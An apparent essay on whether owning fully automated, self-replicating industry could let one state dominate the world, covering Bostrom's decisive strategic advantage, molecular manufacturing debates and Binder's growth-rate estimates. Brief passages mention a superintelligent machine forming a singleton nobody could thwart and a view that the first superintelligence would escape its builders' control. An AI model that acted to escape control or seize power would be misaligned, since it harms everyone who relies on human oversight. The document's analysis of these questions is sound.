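# Would control of automated production give one party a decisive strategic advantage?

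## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the steps of the argument

Automated production is industry in which machines do all the physical and mental work, including making and repairing the machines. No country has it. If one did, the size of its workforce would no longer depend on its population, since its factories could build more machine workers, which could build more factories. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that output could then double every year or faster, and they call this an industrial explosion. A separate question is whether the first party to control such an industry could come to dominate everyone else.

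Suppose two countries, A and B, have equal output. A fully automates its factories, and its output then doubles every year. B does the same two years later and hardly grows in the meantime. By the time B starts, A's output is four times as large, and since both now double every year, the ratio stays at four to one. The ratio depends heavily on how fast output doubles. If it doubled only every five years, the same head start would leave A about 32 per cent larger than B; if it doubled every three months, A would be 256 times as large. Even a lead of 256 to one would not guarantee that A could force B to do what A wants. B might steal the designs and grow faster than A did. It might have nuclear missiles that A cannot stop, or bomb the new factories while there are still few of them.

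### Having the advantage and using it

A would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an actor has this when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, starts from this definition. A state can be the strongest in the world and able to beat any neighbour, and still fall far short of it.

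Such an actor could create what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. An agency with a decisive technological lead could form a singleton by keeping others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on.

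The advantage is an ability, and forming a singleton is one way an actor might use it. An actor could also have the advantage and never use it. A singleton could arise by treaty, without anyone having been able to conquer the rest.

The usual example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that it could in theory have used this monopoly to make itself an unchallengeable world government, and that people at the time seriously discussed the options. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build up its own arsenal, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower later balked at how many people such a war would kill.

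The United States may not have had the advantage it declined to use. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading group post on Bostrom's book, one participant thought that a handful of bombs, quickly replenished, could have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have broken it. A third argued that a government that saw even odds of world hegemony or destruction would probably not have tried. Any future leader would also face this risk, because it would have to act on an estimate of its own superiority that no war had yet tested.

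Pimpale prefers to include willingness in the definition. An actor then has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability, acting alone, and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. Pimpale reasons that an actor who can do this permanently will end up dominant anyway, so there is no need to ask whether it could conquer the world tomorrow. Under this definition, the same weapon may give the advantage to one actor and not to another. For example, a terrorist group might accept a pathogen that spared only a chosen few, while no democracy could plausibly use it. The advantage also need not involve fighting. Pimpale thinks an enforceable treaty that put advanced AI under one international project, with harsh penalties for defectors, would give the advantage jointly to the countries leading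 the project.

The test is easier to apply than Bostrom's definition, because we can ask directly whether A could ban B from building robot factories and enforce the ban. Its weakness is that it depends on political will, which can change with an election or a coup while factories and arsenals remain. B's planners would also have to prepare for what A could do under its next government. It therefore seems better to establish first what automated production would enable A to do, and to consider A's will to do it separately.

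### Military and economic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is easy to confuse with two narrower ideas. The first is a decisive military advantage, which is the ability to defeat a rival's armed forces, including its means of retaliation, without suffering unacceptable losses. Against a nuclear power, nearly all the difficulty lies in defeating the means of retaliation. Deterrence depends on the expectation that the victim of a first strike will be able to strike back, will be willing to do so, and will cause harm that matters to the attacker. As Pimpale observes, an attacker that leaves all three conditions in place can be deterred, however strong it is otherwise.

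Sytsma's term "decisive economic advantage" describes a competition in which an initial lead reinforces itself, widening the gap in productivity and income until the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter without a large outside shock. Sytsma distinguishes this capacity for dominance from any intention to use it. In a short essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma states that the model behind the term covers income gaps, not military or geopolitical power.

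Whether A has a decisive economic advantage over B depends here on whether its lead is growing, not on how large it is. A's steady four-to-one lead would not be decisive, because the ratio stays the same once both economies are doubling every year. Even a ten per cent lead would be decisive if it kept compounding and B could do nothing to stop it.

A party can have one of the three kinds of advantage without another. Suppose A's economic lead over B keeps widening, but B has missile submarines that A cannot find. A then has a decisive economic advantage but not a decisive military one, and if B is prepared to use its missiles as a last resort, A has no strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense either. Now suppose the two economies stay equal and A learns to track all of B's submarines. A may then have a decisive military advantage over B without an economic one, but it might still not dominate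 the world, since there may be a country C whose forces it cannot disarm. If A could defeat all its rivals together but its voters would never allow it to threaten anyone, it would meet Bostrom's definition but fail Pimpale's test.

A private company is an even clearer example of wealth without force. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented under KatjaGrace's post that an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its productive assets confiscated than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He was writing about firms with advanced AI, but robot factories are even more exposed to confiscation because they stand on some government's territory.

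### The five conditions

To get from automated factories to world domination, five things have to be true.

1. Automated industry grows very fast once its machines can build more machines.
2. One party gets there clearly before the others, or starts with a much larger industrial base.
3. The resulting lead widens, or at least lasts long enough to be of use.
4. The additional output converts into military force or other leverage that works even against states with nuclear weapons.
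5. Rivals do not stop the leader in time, whether by sabotage, by war, by forming a coalition or by negotiating limits.

For conquest, all five conditions must hold, so the overall probability is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each one. For illustration, if each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all five hold would be about 59 per cent. If each had a 70 per cent chance, it would be about 17 per cent.

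It would be a mistake, though, to estimate the probabilities of the five conditions separately and multiply them, because the conditions depend on one another. Very fast growth makes a given head start worth more, as the arithmetic for A and B showed, and leaves rivals less time to respond, so someone who accepts a strong form of the first condition should raise their estimates for some of the later ones. But fast growth is also a reason to lower estimates, because the faster A grows, the sooner B may conclude that it must attack now or never.

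The fourth condition should be treated separately because accounts of an AI race often overlook it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They list keeping the lead, avoiding war and converting the lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. They leave open which capabilities would be decisive, whether rivals could retaliate, and whether the project could get its way without violence, for instance through strong defensive technology or credible promises to share the benefits. They also suggest that AI workers able to replace human ones might give their developer a large economic lead that could "potentially be converted into stable control", but they do not explain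 how.

Economic dominance without war does not require the fourth condition, since no army has to be beaten, but it requires a stricter version of the third. A conqueror can rely on a temporary lead if it strikes while the lead lasts, whereas a country trying to outgrow the world needs a lead that keeps widening for years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a leader that grows faster than everyone else until it produces more than 99 per cent of global output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could likely do this, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading abroad.

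The fifth condition also still applies. Forethought sets military intervention aside to study the economics, but a real government might intervene if it saw its share of world output shrinking towards one per cent. In one of Barnett and Scher's main scenarios, states sabotage a rival's AI projects, or threaten to, because they fear for the balance of power. Even if rivals held back, it is unclear how much the leader would have won. B might be richer than it is today, and protected by its own nuclear weapons, while accounting for a negligible part of the world economy. Forethought counts outgrowing a rival in this way as a route to a decisive strategic advantage, but on Pimpale's test it would count only if A could also halt B's technology.

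### Who holds which view

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort the published statements of AI experts into three camps. Their "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents easily and then keep its position. One proponent they quote, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. The doctrine rests mainly on the claim that AI will speed up AI research until rivals cannot close the gap. Automated industry comes later in the argument, as one of several strategic uses of AI, along with cyberattacks and drone swarms. One can therefore accept the doctrine's conclusion but doubt the industrial argument, or the reverse.

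Their "replacement doctrine" covers people who expect AI to take over much or nearly all human work without upsetting the military balance. An older, related line of thought in economics concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others. As Sytsma describes this view, rivals invest and imitate, so early leads erode and only the speed of the erosion is uncertain. History largely supports this view. Britain's near-monopoly on industrial machinery and the United States' dominance in semiconductors both eroded, but neither technology could do the work of its own engineers.

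Others argue that nuclear weapons limit the advantage, regardless of how much a party can produce. Pimpale reports the simplest version of this objection, that even a devastating AI-enabled attack might leave the victim able to launch a few warheads, which might be more than the attacker would accept.

Barnett and Scher belong to the remaining camp in the survey by Amadori and colleagues, the "extinction doctrine". They think nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because whoever built it first would probably fail to control it. Everyone else in this dispute assumes that the owners of the machines would stay in control of them, and the five conditions also assume this. If Barnett and Scher are right, the question of which party would dominate is irrelevant.

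### How soon it could matter

The question may soon matter in practice, because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks that a large part of full automation could be one or two years away. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

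The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The group had already moved towards earlier dates in 2026, when Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward a median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that change this much within a year deserve only limited confidence, but the changes have been towards earlier dates.

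Some writers have changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing.

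These forecasts concern work done at a computer, which is the more important limit for the argument about industry. An AI that could do every office job in 2028 could design a robot factory and plan its supply chain, but people or machines would still have to dig the ore, pour the concrete and assemble the first robots. The head start may also be smaller than it looks. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a US company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Both countries might then begin building at nearly the same time.

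## The argument before modern AI: self-reproducing factories and nanotechnology

Self-copying machines were a topic in mathematics before anyone treated them as a source of military power. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, asked whether a machine could build another as complex as itself. A common argument held that it could not, because to copy itself a machine would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself too, and so on without end.

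Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, recount how von Neumann avoided the regress. He imagined a machine that follows a tape of instructions in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a second body like its own. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. Because the machine copies the tape, the tape has to describe only the body and not itself. He later worked out a rigorous version on a grid of squares, where each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

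Self-copying is therefore logically possible. But von Neumann's first machine uses ready-made parts, and a real factory would have to make its own from rock.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group sketched such a factory for the Moon. It would start from a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. After a year of unpacking, the seed would form a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, a fabrication section would cast and cut parts, and an assembly section would turn the parts into machines, including more of the factory. Five paving robots would melt soil into slabs so the disc could spread. The group assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough to copy itself once a year. It called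 its component figures crude estimates.

How fast the number of factories would grow depends on how they divide the work. If each builds only its own copy, the number doubles every working year. If they all work together on one copy at a time, N factories finish it in 1/N of a year, and the number grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

| Working years | Calendar years | Tons per year, each factory copying itself | Tons per year, factories cooperating |
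|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 million | 184 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The last figure is close to the group's estimate of humanity's entire industrial output at the time, about four billion tons a year. The study's headline claim of a million tons a year within ten years holds only if the factories cooperate and time is counted in working years. Each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered plant is idle during the two-week lunar night.

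The same investment produces far less without copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, describes an earlier NASA exercise in which a 100-ton lunar plant had to make a million tons of solar cells. A plant that could not copy itself would have needed 6,000 years. If a plant with the same initial output first doubled once a year for twelve years, it could then finish the job in about a year and a half.

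The difficulty is closure, the group's term for a factory's ability to make everything it consists of. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of itself. The rest, such as microelectronics and ball bearings, would come from Earth as "vitamin parts". By Freitas and Gilbreath's figures, the last few per cent require by far the most raw material. Reaching 90 per cent would take 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84-element mix of American industry.

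Imports would also have to grow as fast as the factory. At a million tons a year, a 4 per cent shortfall is 40,000 tons, or 400 times the weight of the original seed. Whoever supplied those parts could stop the growth by withholding them. The problem is easier on Earth because human industry as a whole already makes all of its own machines, though nobody knew how small a part of it could do so alone.

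### Molecular manufacturing as a military problem

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler extended the idea of self-reproducing factories to the molecular scale. He described "assemblers", machines that would build things, including more assemblers, by guiding reactive molecules into place. He warned that the first state to have them could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. In the twentieth-anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), Drexler wrote that tiny self-copying machines had turned out to be unnecessary, and that a 10-kilogram desktop factory could make its own weight in products in hours or less. This doesn't change the military argument, because those products could be more factories.

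Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland gave the most detailed version in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He supposed that the basic machines might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes, and that a country could build up to the limit of its raw materials in as little as a day. Each generation of copying that a country fell behind would roughly double its rival's advantage in forces. A six-hour delay is 24 generations, which in theory would give the leader almost 17 million times the forces of its rival, unless it ran out of raw materials first.

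Gubrud borrowed two tests of stability from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead of the rival brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first brings one. He thought a confrontation between roughly equal powers with this technology would be unstable in both ways.

He did not expect one power to win. Arriving early would be very expensive, so a leader would gain a few years at most, and several countries would probably arrive at about the same time. Nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack until the new systems were highly refined, and even then politicians in a democracy would hesitate to disarm a large power that had not provoked them. He thought a state with a big enough lead could probably disarm all its rivals, but no state was likely to get such a lead. Rivals would still arm for fear that one of them would. He concluded that the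 likely result was war, and that only an integrated international security system could prevent it.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took domination by one state more seriously. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix argued that a temporary lead would tempt its holder to strike first. This would lead either to a series of increasingly destructive wars or to global domination by a victor who would have to deny the technology to everyone else. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Treder argued that nuclear deterrence and trade had prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would undermine both.

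The physicist Jürgen Altmann was more cautious. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), he allowed that universal assemblers might never materialise. He discussed them in separate sections and concentrated on uses he thought possible within 10 to 20 years, such as small missiles, metal-free firearms and implants in soldiers' bodies. For the dangerous uses he proposed preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before anyone deploys the weapons. *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2009), the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' review of 59 foresight studies, concluded that new weapons could make large parts of conventional arsenals obsolete, but that it was unclear whether an arms race would follow.

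### Smalley's doubts, and what happened to the machines

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought that assemblers were impossible. According to the Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, he objected in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He argued that real fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to work in so small a space, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. In the letters collected as *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the natural machines in living cells, also position reactive molecules without them.

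The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News*, in an exchange introduced by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he replied that enzymes work in water and that such chemistry cannot make steel or silicon crystals. This seems the better objection, because it bears on what the factories could produce. An industry limited to the materials found in living things might still copy itself quickly, but its weapons would be weaker than the ones Gubrud and Phoenix had in mind.

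Drexler complains that molecular manufacturing became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. A nanotechnology bill in Congress was going to order a study of molecular manufacturing, but the version that passed ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. According to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, Alliance spokesman Mark Modzelewski explained that neither scientists nor Congress wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". In 2006 a National Research Council committee examined the technical case for molecular manufacturing. It found that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence, and called for experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgement at last, though it left open whether the machines would work.

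Nobody has built them. In 2003, Phoenix had very little doubt that they would arrive within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. The problem profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites a guess by the researcher Ben Snodin that advanced nanotechnology has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. Snodin calls the guess unstable, and the profile adds that automating science could make the technology arrive much sooner.

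The strategic argument has lasted because it never depended on nanotechnology alone. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that people, rather than materials or technology, limited the scale of industrial and military production, and that computers able to replace human brains would remove this limit even without nanotechnology. He noted that any fully automated production system could in principle copy itself, though much more slowly than molecular machines. Forethought and others now make a similar argument about robots directed by AI, and treat nanotechnology as a late stage at most.

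### Which steps need nanotechnology

The argument for instability has four steps, which do not all survive the change from molecules to robots.

The argument begins with the claim that fast production makes stockpiles obsolete. If output doubles at regular intervals, each interval produces more than all the earlier ones together, as 16 is more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8, so a rival's old arsenal counts for less with every doubling. The same arithmetic applies to robots, though they would double more slowly than molecular factories. Stockpiles could also lose value as weapons improve. According to Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, new weapons would become obsolete almost immediately, which would make them hard to stockpile. That depends on how fast somebody can design and test better ones, and AI engineers might speed this up without nanotechnology.

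Nuclear weapons differ here because they are mainly meant for use against cities rather than other nuclear weapons. An old warhead can still destroy a city, however many warheads the other side has. By Gubrud's figures, the world's stockpile peaked at close to 50,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and the superpowers could have built several times as many but had no reason to. So the first step applies to tanks, aircraft and interceptors, but much less to an arsenal kept for retaliation, unless the new weapons can destroy or stop it.

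Treder next reasoned that countries able to make everything from local materials would depend less on trade and so have less incentive to stay on good terms. Of the four steps, this one depends most on nanotechnology. Molecular factories would work mainly with common light elements such as carbon. Robot factories would need something closer to the 84 elements used by American industry, along with chips that few places can make, so their owners would keep trading or fight over mines. The step is weak in any case, because the United States and the Soviet Union traded little and never went to war with each other, whereas Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

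The third step in the argument is that a small lead in time can become a large lead in arms. The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, which lost most of its value once the Soviet Union had enough bombs of its own. If the contest had been between industries that doubled their output every year, a four-year lead would have given the leader sixteen times its rival's output. On the lunar factory's faster schedule, which doubles output about every 1.4 calendar years, the ratio would have been about seven to one. This step requires a doubling time that is short compared with the lead, but it does not require nanotechnology.

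With a very short doubling time, though, the leader's advantage can be brief. If both sides end up at the same limit of materials and energy, the follower reaches it after a delay equal to the leader's head start. A country six hours ahead with molecular factories would have an overwhelming advantage, but it would have to use it the same day. With robots, the advantage would be far smaller, like A's four to one over B, but it would last for years. The leader could prolong its advantage by seizing resources the follower needs, and Gubrud expected both sides to try this in the oceans and in space.

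Finally, each side fears waiting. A country that expects to be outbuilt has a reason to arm at once and perhaps to attack, as theories of preventive war describe. Nuclear deterrence eventually reduced this fear, since neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. But Gubrud pointed to the thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces stood ready to strike first, and he expected a new technology to go through a similar period.

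Much of the extra danger he and Treder saw came from the small size of the machines. Swarms of tiny weapons would mingle in the sea, so close together that a surprise attack could hit everything at once. Treder added that countries can track the large industrial plants that nuclear programmes need, but would find it nearly impossible to know what a neighbour's molecular factories could produce overnight. Robot factories would be easy to see because of their mines, power stations and acres of new buildings. A rival would be much less likely to be surprised by a finished arsenal, but it could measure from satellite pictures how fast it was falling behind.

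## How fast fully automated industry could reproduce itself

The NASA group assumed that its lunar factory could copy itself in one working year. For industry on Earth, we can calculate this time because governments record what every industry buys and how much equipment it owns. The calculation depends on the large assumption that machines can do every job in the mines, factories and power stations involved.

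### Why workers limit growth today

If a country doubled its lathes, lorries and steel mills overnight, its output would not double, because it would not have enough people to run them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that neoclassical growth models predict that income per person stops rising once an economy reaches the limit set by its technology. To explain why rich countries have kept growing, later models let output feed back into new ideas, health and education.

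Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, much as Gubrud did in 1997, that the limit disappears once factories can make the workers. Binder reasons that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, could also operate robots. Factories could then make robots as they make lathes, and an economy could add machines and workers together in whatever proportion it needed, so growth could compound without any new ideas.

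A fully automated economy would also have a reason to invest much more, because extra factories would no longer need staff to be useful. Today the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

### The von Neumann growth rate

Consider an economy with a single good that serves as both material and equipment. Production uses up a share *a* of each year's output. Every unit of yearly output requires *k* units of equipment, and a fraction *d* of the equipment wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining share of output, 1 − *a*, becomes new equipment, and the economy grows at the rate

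g = (1 − a)/k − d

For illustration, let *a* be 0.5, *k* 0.6 and *d* 0.07. An economy that produces 100 units a year uses up 50 of them and turns the other 50 into equipment. It already has 60 units of equipment, so it adds to the stock at a rate of 83 per cent a year. Wear removes 7 per cent a year, which leaves a growth rate of about 0.76 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by 0.76, or about 11 months.

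The result, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. It depends heavily on *k*. If the machines ran twice as many hours a week, half as many could produce the same output, and the rate would rise from 0.76 to 1.6.

A real economy has hundreds of goods. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record the inputs used to make each one. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how many dollars' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

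The three numbers of the simple economy now become three tables. *A* contains the materials each industry uses up, *B* the equipment it needs and *D* the yearly replacement of worn-out equipment, all per dollar of output. If *x* is the list of every industry's output, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

In this equation, everything the economy produces goes into materials, replacements or new equipment. For steady growth, all industries must expand at the same rate *g*, or some would run short of what others supply. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that one mix of industries can grow this way, and that no other mix can sustain faster growth. With one good, the equation reduces to the formula above.

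### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, applies this method to American data. Part 1 uses the government's 2017 tables for 398 industries and adds the public roads, waterworks and power plants that private industry depends on. It assumes that machines do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. The Part 1 figures here come from Binder's revision of 9 May 2026, which has more realistic costs for robots and computing than the original, and somewhat lower growth rates.

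The result depends on how heavily plants use their machines, so Binder calculates it for four levels of utilisation. "Current" means that plants run as they do now. "Full production" means that they keep their present shifts but leave no machine idle. "Emergency" means that they run round the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week, without any stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the emergency level and this maximum.

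| Utilisation | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, central costs | Growth per year, tenfold costs | Doubling time, central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder's central estimate is 0.788 a year at emergency utilisation. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. At that price, a robot would pay for itself in about six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour worth $30 an hour. Binder also assumes that one AI server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, can replace about 130 workers.

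Labour this cheap hardly slows growth. Even if robots and computing cost nothing, the growth rate would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85, because the economy would still have to build its steel mills and machine tools. But the cost of computing is very uncertain. Binder bases it on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000, so the tenfold case does not cover the pessimistic end. Binder responds that AI is already far cheaper than people at tasks it can do, such as transcription, and that the cost of a given ability falls every year.

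The next table shows how other changes affect the central estimate.

| Change to the central case of 0.788 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay of 6 months for buildings and 3 for equipment | 0.63 | 1.1 years |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much equipment | 0.695 | 1.0 years |
| Mining, oil and gas need five times as much equipment | 0.498 | 1.4 years |
| All energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
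| All energy from solar power with 4-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Delays of 6 months and 1 month, and twice the mining equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up materials and produces nothing. In the economy with one good, if the average delay is *t* years, the new growth rate *g* multiplied by e^(gt) equals the growth rate without the delay. A delay of three months would reduce the growth rate from 0.76 to about 0.65. The same delay reduces growth more in a faster-growing economy, because the tied-up materials could have produced more in the meantime.

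The delays in the table are fairly cautious. Builders use materials gradually, so the average delay between using materials and finishing the building is only about half the construction time. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a building that takes a year to construct. Most factories take one to two years to build today, but Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. Even if buildings took four years to construct, for an average delay of two years, growth would still be nearly 0.5 a year.

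To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard rule for optimal saving, under which actual growth is (g − ρ)/θ. Here ρ measures how much people discount the future, and θ how reluctant they are to consume less now to consume more later. His results correspond to a ρ of 0.1 and a θ of 1.5. In his simpler example from the August 2026 article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

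How much each state saves would be important in a contest between them. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the other would produce about twice as much, so both have a reason to hold consumption down.

Production methods, however, would give neither side much advantage. Binder repeats the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with coarser tables and free labour. He gets 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. China is not a member, so the comparison leaves out the United States' most likely rival.

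All these figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which Binder considers conservative because firms designed those methods around human workers and their wages. In a later part of the series, he lets firms change their methods without inventing new ones. They stop building offices and driver's cabs, and they buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is poor value when capacity doubles every year. They also return to some older methods, because a steel mill of 1947 employed more workers but needed less machinery per ton.

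His central range is then a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower part of the range is easier to defend, because a factory without people clearly needs no offices, and removing them is enough to bring growth to 0.88 a year if construction is fast. The upper part depends on guesses about how flimsy a machine can be, and on comparing products from 1947 with those of 2017.

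### Metals, fuel and land

Growth uses up the best mineral deposits first, and poorer ones need more equipment per ton. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton as today, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year.

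Copper could become a problem later. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. An economy ten times as large would push this towards 0.15 per cent. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is dispersed within ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium is far more abundant and can replace copper in most electrical uses.

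Oil would run short much sooner, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. There is enough coal, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy without fossil fuels would need more equipment for each unit of energy, so the solar and nuclear cases in the table grow more slowly. Both use costs projected for 2030. The solar case assumes four hours of battery storage, which would not last through a night, so its growth rate is probably too high.

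Binder's combined case accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels only by doubling the equipment that mining needs, which seems too generous. If we apply the same delays and saving rule to his solar figure, growth is roughly 0.4 a year with full reinvestment and 0.2 if some output is consumed. At the second rate, the doubling time is about three and a half years, so Country A's two-year head start would make it only about one and a half times as large as B, instead of four times.

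Land is the more basic limit. According to Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels on all its land could deliver about 6,000. That allows a little over eight doublings, so an economy that ran on solar power and doubled every year would cover the continents with panels in less than a decade, unless it used energy more efficiently or expanded into the oceans or space. The panels in Part 4 require iodine and caesium, and today's known reserves of these would run out much earlier, at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs could do without caesium.

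### The case for doublings in weeks or days

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) start from a similar growth rate and expect it to rise much further. They wrote *The Industrial Explosion* for the research organisation Forethought and describe it as a rough note. They divide the growth into three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology replaces the robots.

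In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras while an AI advises each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff who take up manual work. This looks too high, because the new workers would also need machines. Binder's utilisation figures imply that existing plants could only slightly more than double their output by running every hour of the week. The rest of the increase would have to come from more equipment or much better use of existing equipment.

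To estimate the initial doubling time for the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar start with American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten it to a year or less because automated plants could run day and night under better management.

The other estimate begins with a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that makes it, since the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories had to double within a year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover about ten times as much of that cost. Adding this and the time it takes to build a factory raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two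 years, and savings on human cognitive labour bring it back to about one.

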